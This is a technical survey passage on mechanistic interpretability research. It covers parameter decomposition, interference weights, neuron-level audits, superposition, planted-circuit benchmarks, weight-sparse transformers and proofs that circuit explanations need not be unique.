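After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. To explain this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve it while an adversary tampered with the rest. They found a set of 150 pieces, counting a piece separately at each token. They then used gradients to trace how the pieces influence one another.

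One of the two main pathways starts at "princess". Pieces in the first MLP block pass a signal associated with women to the last attention layer, which carries it to "lost" and raises the score of "her". Removing the attention piece that writes this signal changed the model's top answer to "his". The other pathway starts at "lost", where MLP pieces respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

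A search without the adversary kept only six pieces, almost all of them from these two pathways. On their own, they gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, well above the full model's, and would count as an excellent circuit by the usual test of faithfulness. But when an adversary could set the remaining pieces to any strength, the probability fell below 0.05%, compared with 44.3% for the 150-piece circuit.

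The six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out whatever suppresses rival answers. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because researchers usually test them with everything else removed in one fixed way. Their results are strong evidence that the six pieces are not a full explanation, but weaker evidence that the intact model relies on all 150, since an adversary can create activations that no real input produces.

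A similar prompt about a prince, which the model continues with "his", gave a circuit of 160 pieces. It shares 95 of the 150 pieces in the princess circuit, at the same token positions. The search without an adversary again found six pieces. When the team ran the princess prompt on only those six, the model output "his", which suggests that the model uses the male pronoun unless something overrides it.

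These diagrams show only how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt. They don't specify how the pieces combine in the nonlinear steps, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from the diagrams alone.

### A hand edit

Since each piece is part of the weights, researchers can change the model by editing a piece. One piece in the third MLP block responds to what Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues kept this piece's input direction and replaced its output direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then completed emoticons as surprised faces, without further training.

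For comparison, they used a common technique called LoRA to train a small add-on to the same matrix to make the same change. With 947 training examples, the add-on had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both on nearby words and on other text. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby words but more on other text. The team chose emoticons because several pieces seemed to deal only with them. The edit is good evidence that this piece does what its label suggests, but other behaviours may not have a piece that deals only with them.

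### Cost and dependence on the objective

Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training took 400,000 steps, each with several rounds of adversarial search. Larger models will probably need a larger importance network and may need more rounds. Researchers also have to tune several settings for each new model, and the results are especially sensitive to the penalty on importance. If the penalty is too high, the pieces no longer reproduce the model, and if it is too low, too many are active at once.

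The pieces also depend on the chosen definition of simplicity. A rank-one matrix is simple as a matrix, but it may take part in a complex computation. Bushnaq and colleagues see no reason to think their penalties are the best ones.

Repeated training runs help check this. When the team varied the starting number of pieces from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed active each time, counting any piece active at least once per million tokens. VPD therefore avoids the feature splitting that affects learned dictionaries. However, the pieces themselves differed between runs. The team matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another that differed only in its random starting values. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

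The directions that the pieces read and write matched better when compared separately, at 0.52 and 0.48. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders 0.61, but they reached only 0.44 and 0.35 when trained on the final output. Much of the instability may therefore come from training on the output, which many different sets of parts can reproduce equally well.

This is a problem for Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the method could settle what a "feature" is. They proposed defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so "car or cat" would be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination. If two training runs find different mechanisms, they also give different lists of features. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

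### Large weights that do no good

To understand a model from its weights, we also need to know which weights matter. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder on its MLP block and calculated the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output words. These connections all pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training can't set each one separately, and strengthening a useful connection also changes others. The researchers call useless or harmful connections interference weights.

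For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output word makes "utions" (as in "solutions") more likely. In the model's training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only take probability away from the right answer.

Turner, Wu and Batson scored weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to an output word, it is

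½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability the model gives the word. With a source of strength 1, a weight of 2 towards a word with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 towards a word with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.031, about 150 times as much. A large weight can thus be ineffective because other parts of the model have already ruled the word out.

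A weight's *helpfulness* is how much removing it increases the model's loss on average, so a harmful weight has a negative score. This is the more direct measure, but it takes far more computation for weights that don't lead straight to the output.

A weight's size was a poor guide to how effective it was and to whether it was helpful or harmful, much as firing strength is a poor guide for neurons. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For one feature that fires on line breaks, the largest positive weights came from token positions, but position information arriving through attention almost exactly cancelled these inputs. Effectiveness was a better guide to whether a weight was helpful. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately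 effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is about 50 million, for a model with fewer than 3 million parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, so a better way of scoring them probably wouldn't shrink the list much. Just 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights. Removing many weights at once may also do more damage than their separate scores suggest.

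Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the problem is the choice of units. Describing the same computation in terms of parts of speech instead of individual tokens, for example, might take far fewer connections. Parameter decomposition offers different units, but Turner, Wu and Batson expect its pieces to interfere in a similar way, because one piece's output also reaches the next through the residual stream. Some researchers instead train models whose weights are mostly zero from the start, which leaves fewer connections to interpret.

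## Audits of individual neurons

Learned dictionaries and parameter decomposition both replace a network's neurons with parts that a second training process finds. This makes sense only if the neurons themselves are hard to understand. Researchers can test this by sampling a model's neurons and grading whether each one has a function that a person could describe.

Two audits in 2023 suggested that very few neurons have a clear interpretation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues graded neurons from Anthropic's one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI automated its audit of GPT-2. One language model wrote a description of each neuron, and another used the description to predict the neuron's activations. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the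 descriptions captured more than half the variance of the activations for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

Explaining half the variance in a neuron's activation is a demanding standard. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "coffee", which makes up 1% of a text, 4 on other words for food and drink, which make up another 10%, and 0 on everything else. The description "fires on coffee" explains only 39% of the variance, although it correctly identifies all the strongest activations. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron has no clear function, or just that the description leaves out its weaker activations.

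### Second thoughts about InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and later started the OpenAI project. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which he rejects the pessimistic reading of both. He argues that weak tools and flawed architectures made neurons look worse than they are, and that researchers can study most neurons directly. He calls this a working hypothesis.

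Cammarata's case begins with the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, for years the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, 高 (2026) lists other images that excite the neuron, including pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, inhibit it. These additional images are better evidence for the V-shape label than the cats and cars are, because "cat or car" wouldn't predict them. The V-shape label fits less obviously with the cat legs that *Zoom In* also mentioned.

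The other famous example is the circuit in which a car feature spreads over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there in superposition, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination, and Cammarata says none do. According to 高, his team traced gradients through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. They had looked like dog neurons because the training set contains far more dogs than cars, so images optimised to excite them tended to turn into dogs.

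*Zoom In* showed only this one circuit of its kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. Losing this circuit removes an influential piece of evidence that real networks use superposition. It doesn't affect the toy models, which show only that a network *can* store features this way.

### Retraining the same network

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that others had designed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

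If InceptionV1's neurons were messy because it had too few of them, a network with the same number of neurons and the same data should have been just as messy. The result therefore counts against superposition as the explanation, if one accepts the grading. It also fits Dey and colleagues' finding that single neurons explain AlexNet poorly, because AlexNet is an even older design.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. 高 describes a more extreme test, which cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. One neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected circles. Under superposition, one might have expected each of the ten neurons to mix unrelated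 things.

Superposition may not predict a jumble here. In the toy models, networks used superposition only for rare features. Curves appear in most photographs, although a curve at a given angle is rare at any one spot. The experiment shows that this layer merged related features when it had far too few neurons, but it doesn't show what happens in layers that handle thousands of rare concepts.

### Recursive generalization

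Cammarata explains neurons that seem to detect unrelated things as the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training to things related to those it already detects, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, but "diy" connects the two.

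He first suggested the idea with colleagues in a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before he had watched neurons develop. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They were also expanding to respond to related features, but they expanded too far.

However, a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. 高 gives the example of a chain from yellow rapeseed flowers to dogs in a field of them to broccoli. To test the idea properly, a researcher would need to predict a neuron's next offshoot before it appears, or show that judges find weaker links between randomly paired concepts than between concepts that share a neuron. Watching the steps occur in order during training is a good start, because it rules out some chains that a person might invent afterwards.

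### Ninety per cent of poles

Cammarata's headline figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. It counts poles, which are each neuron's positive and negative activations taken separately.

| Estimated share of poles | Verdict |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models are newer, the tools are better, and the measure has changed from how much variance a description captures to how many functions a pole has.

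Counting poles instead of neurons also makes neurons look simpler than they are. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs may be unrelated, though sometimes they are related, as with Gemma's neuron for plural and singular verbs.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on several thresholds. The most important is how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says that including weak activations adds related functions more than it makes a neuron unreadable. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

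Mistakes can also make a neuron look less selective than it is. His team's tool flagged some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated, but many of them came just before the word "boat". The tool missed the connection because it checked only the preceding text.

The deeper problem is that nobody has defined "one job". In Cammarata's example, one researcher might count closely related idioms in two languages as one job, and another might count them as two. *NeuronScope* (2026) draws finer distinctions. It uses several AI agents to cluster a neuron's activations by meaning and then refines a separate explanation for each cluster. It might split a neuron into one cluster about causation and another about prepositions, where a more lenient judge would write "connecting words" and count one job. Cammarata thinks that the exact count matters little and that the reason things share a neuron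 matters more.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. A 90% score for neurons would therefore be stronger evidence that neurons are special if random directions scored much lower with the same judges and thresholds.

 inneratom-ai announced in November 2026 that a labelling study of the 90% claim would follow the work on how many neurons each model needs.

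### Grouping activations by circuit

In Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges and colleagues try to identify a neuron's separate functions from its connections to other neurons, rather than from similarities between the texts that activate it. For each strong activation of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then group activations with similar connections into "modes". A mode can include passages on different subjects if the neuron has the same function in each, and similar passages can fall into different modes.

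Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Similarity of connections is a better criterion than similarity of meaning, because it concerns what the network does with the neuron. But someone still has to judge how similar two sets of connections must be to count as a match. ADAG groups whole neurons by their connections, and the boundaries between its groups were partly arbitrary for the same reason.

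The team then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. In one test of these descriptions, a language model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Telling the passages where a neuron fires from random text is an easy test of a description. The description "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from random passages nearly as well as "Colorado" would. An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also 4,995 where it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would be correct.

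Tigges and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a description could replace the neuron. They ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then used activations simulated from the description to repair the damage. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of this could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean a recovery of about 0.058, or 58% of the full damage.

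Even so, the test is more informative than the 95% figure, because a description has to give roughly the right activation strength at each token, and the test weights errors by how much they harm the model. It leaves out weak activations, however, so it provides little evidence about them.

The agents could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A loose summary of the top examples would probably not be enough to do this. But like the images from activation maximisation, such text shows what makes a neuron fire very strongly, and the neuron may behave differently at ordinary strengths.

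The team ran baselines with random directions too, although the 95% and 73% are figures for neurons alone.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still do the same thing each time, because its output vector never changes. Shone and Dunlap, in the Anthropic Fellows Program, therefore study what neurons add to the residual stream. They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words that a direction makes more likely. They check their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

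Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for both the password-cracking tool and the Gospel writer, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by its inputs. Its activation is negative whenever its gate is open (that is, whenever g · x is positive), so it adds a positive multiple of −w, where w is its output vector. To find the word it promotes, a researcher therefore has to read −w rather than w.

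Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that promotes one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative wouldn't count, because it doesn't promote both at once. At a 1% rate, a circuit of 200 active neurons would contain about two such cases. This result is consistent with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but it makes that observation matter less, because most of these neurons contribute one concept at a time.

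They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, so that researchers would need a new dictionary for each layer and could hardly compare neurons in different layers. Roughly fixed meanings make it much easier to follow a concept through the model.

Their third result is that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be stored across many neurons that are still individually interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from the same view of a neuron, as a fixed vector that the context switches on, and reports experiments that use neurons as detectors and steering tools.

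The readings have the same limitation as the lens, because an output vector gets the same reading in every context, even where later layers use it differently. They also don't account for effects that change with a vector's strength, as happens with Hewitt's steering vector. Switching neurons off is a partial safeguard because it tests their effect in the model itself.

### Where superposition might be

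Readable neurons and superposition can exist in the same model. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical transformer compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity can represent its features without compressing them.

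Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, gives as one reason that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. All the layers share it, and in GPT-2 Small it has only a quarter as many dimensions as a single MLP layer has neurons. She also thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for the model to work well. A model could use some of its neurons to correct the errors, but she thinks the drawbacks would probably outweigh the benefits.

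Her remaining reason is an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model's weights into pieces, and fewer MLP pieces stayed in use than the model has MLP neurons. If the MLP layers held many more mechanisms than neurons, we would expect more pieces than neurons to stay in use. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one model, the count depends on the method's penalties, and the method may have missed rare mechanisms.

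A language model could know more facts than it has neurons, even without superposition, if each neuron helped with many facts. The "John" neuron may work this way, since adding "John" can help with many facts about people and things called John. If each fact used three neurons from a pool of 20, there would be 1,140 possible combinations, and every neuron could still have one describable job. This is a possible answer to an objection Linsefors raises herself, that language models know more facts than they have neurons.

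*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also attributes interference to the narrow residual stream, but unlike her, it assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. It replaces the neurons with transcoder features, so its results don't test that assumption.

Even without superposition, individual neurons might not be readable. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. A layer with two neurons could store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Linsefors's argument rules out superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons, but it does not rule out this misalignment between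 features and neurons.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly doubt how much follows from it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals, and says the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

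The 90% and the 0.01% are compatible because a neuron's label is only a small part of an explanation. Olah compares a neural network to a computer program, in which labelled neurons are like variables with sensible names and the weights contain the instructions. Someone still has to work out how thousands of neurons combine. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to preserve most of one simple grammatical behaviour. In a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand would number between 18,000 and 37,000, and some of them could matter to the behaviour being explained.

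The choice of text may matter as much as the number of neurons. testingthewaters wants the same tests run on prompts unlike ordinary writing, such as gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also proposes that any explanation of a neuron or circuit should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt. The 95% and 73% figures don't measure this, because they concern a neuron's activations and their effect on loss, not what the model will do next in an unfamiliar situation.

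## Networks with known mechanisms and proofs about uniqueness

Nobody knows the full mechanism behind any behaviour of a model like Llama 3.1, so a proposed circuit can pass every available test and still be wrong. Researchers therefore also try their methods on networks whose mechanism they know, so they can compare the proposed circuit with the right answer. This comparison assumes there is only one right answer, and two theoretical papers from 2025 give reasons to doubt that assumption.

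### Planted circuits

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to specify it in advance. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Miller and colleagues used a compiled network to compare types of ablation. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on a compiled network may fail on a trained one.

InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of networks trained by gradient descent with an objective that also rewards following a circuit specified in advance. Swapping an activation inside the circuit should change the output as the circuit implies, while swaps outside the circuit should have no effect on it.

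In small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, nobody planted the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues worked it out in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network represents the numbers a and b as sines and cosines, and it scores each possible answer c by adding up terms that are roughly proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

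for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1, the answers on either side also score 0.998, but each k has different near misses, so the right answer stands out once several terms are added. There are only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check the formula on all of them.

### Scores on the benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes a network with a planted circuit for the indirect-object task. A method scores every connection between the network's parts, and the benchmark computes the probability that a connection inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect method gets 1. For ordinary language models, the benchmark instead uses the average distance of faithfulness from 1, where 0 is best. Arora and colleagues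 tested RelP on this same measure.

The table gives some of the results that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports from a public competition on the benchmark.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
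| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Even the best of these methods ranks a connection outside the planted circuit above one inside it 19% of the time. If a network had 1,000 connections outside the circuit, a connection inside it would rank below 190 of them on average.

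The methods also rank differently from column to column. Attribution patching with average values comes second on the planted circuit but does far worse than the other three methods on GPT-2. Integrated gradients over activations comes first on the planted circuit and last of the four on the science questions. A near-perfect faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right connections. But this comparison uses only one planted circuit, and the ranking might change with another.

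*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks only test whether methods locate a circuit. Even a perfect score would not show what the connected parts do. The paper uses InterpBench's networks to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit.

### Wrong circuits with better scores

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether faithfulness scores favour the better of two circuits. They ran four circuit-finding methods 30 times each on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models, and made every circuit the same size as the planted or published one. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts.

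In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits found with integrated gradients agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the planted circuit did. In the tenth, both kinds of circuit always agreed with the full model. The largest gap was about 2.5 percentage points. Choosing the circuit with the highest agreement would therefore often miss the planted one.

Researchers more often choose circuits by a faithfulness score, which in this study measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits that the same method had found. The circuit with the better score had lower agreement in 2.5–16.2% of the InterpBench pairs, depending on the method, and in 13.2–24.4% of the pairs from pretrained models. Most of these errors were small, with an average loss of agreement under 2 points for every method. With 100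 prompts, a loss that small could be partly noise.

Zero ablation led to much worse errors. In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues replaced some of the planted circuit's connections with others. The score ranked the altered circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, even though in those cases the altered circuits' agreement with the full model was 61 points lower on average. Part of this gap may arise because they always measured agreement by substituting activations from other prompts, which tests something different from zero ablation.

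They also tested whether the replaced activations caused the errors. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original activations outside the circuits and compared the scores again. In 96 pairs, they found a set of activations that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Allowing up to 50 attempts per pair made reversals easier to find. But in 60 pairs, restoring the missing inputs to about one part in twenty was enough, so a small change in the test conditions can determine which circuit ranks higher.

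### Training networks with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make circuits easier to check by training language models with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

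In a transformer with sparse weight matrices, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates. Sparsity also gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in ordinary transformers, because rotating the residual stream would make the sparse matrices dense.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and other units that kept the loss at 0.15 when every other unit was fixed at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's units severely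 damaged performance on its task.

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block is active on both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit needs the first neuron even though it doesn't distinguish single from double marks.

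Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, the model should close a nested list with one bracket instead of two when the list is long enough. For example, if the threshold were 0.07, two open brackets would give an average of 0.10 after 20 tokens, which is above the threshold, but only 0.05 after 40. Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full model and in dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicts behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, which is what testingthewaters asked for.

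Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They studied only three circuits closely. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

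To learn about ordinary dense models, researchers trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and a dense model's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models' signals correspond, but the dense model could still process them through a different circuit.

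A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, describes an automated test of whether single weights can be understood across all the training text, where one weight may take part in several circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70m. The paper also counts every zero weight as trivially interpretable, so its claim about "a large fraction of parameters" is less impressive than the result for nonzero weights.

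### One small network, 45,543 readings

More than one small circuit can pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* checks for this in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the cutoff at 1.5. Both readings fit every input. The choices for different neurons combine, and the 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

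The researchers had the same problem when they started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. One can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms and could match both to groups of neurons so that every swap had the predicted effect. They found 159 such matches in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and none of these networks had exactly one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. A language model performs many more tasks than this network, which might limit the number of explanations, but it also has far more neurons.

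The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a perfect circuit plus a harmless extra neuron counts as a second circuit. The study also allowed only true-or-false variables, which excludes the best description of the example neuron, that it adds its inputs. However, the researchers report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Two circuits that each compute XOR may both be real, because a network can contain two routes to the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. For example, disabling the routes separately and then together can show whether either alone is enough to produce the answer. If so, the correct explanation would include both.

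*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This reply is convincing if the rival explanations agree on every input that matters. We can check this for XOR by trying all four possible inputs, but two circuits for a language model could agree on 300 sentences and disagree on the next.

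### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search applies a rotation, which is a linear map, to a layer's activations before swapping some of the coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions it can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task.

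The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends, as with all possible sentences. It also assumes that every layer turns different inputs into different activation vectors, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are roughly true of language models, though they accept that some networks violate them.

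If every input produces a different activation vector, the vector identifies the input. An unrestricted map can therefore work like a lookup table that finds the value of the algorithm's variable for each input and stores it in the coordinates that researchers will swap. After the swap, the map converts the result into an activation vector that makes the network produce the predicted output. Because the map carries out the algorithm itself, the swap succeeds whether or not the network computed the variable.

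The researchers also found such maps in practice. On the indirect-object task, flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in Pythia models with random weights. Flexible maps could also align the algorithm with small trained models that can't do the task. For the largest model the researchers studied closely, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had been trained and could do the task.

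That difference is an argument for allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. But researchers who search only with linear maps would have trouble finding an exception. Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and Geiger and colleagues had some success with linear maps in random networks with very large hidden layers.

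Testing the map on a new kind of input is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, as a lookup table with no entries for the new names would. This matters for MIB's second track, where methods must find where a model represents a given variable. In Mueller and colleagues' first comparison, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the original coordinates. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear maps later improved results substantially. The theorem is a reason to be wary of those gains, but the benchmark's private test for the indirect-object task does use unseen names.

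### From a sample to every input

A lookup table can match a real mechanism on every input in a sample, so the size and variety of the sample matter. Arora and colleagues tested their circuits for subject-verb agreement on 40 held-out pairs per template. A circuit that fails on 7% of such sentences would still have about a 5% chance of giving the right verb on all 40, so a perfect score rules out only failure rates above roughly 7%. It would take about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one input in 10,000.

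Even these figures are valid only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs that matter. The 40 pairs follow the same template as the 300 used to find the circuit, so they test new words but not new sentence structures. For rare inputs, it is more efficient to look for failures deliberately, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents another option, a way to find circuits with provable guarantees.

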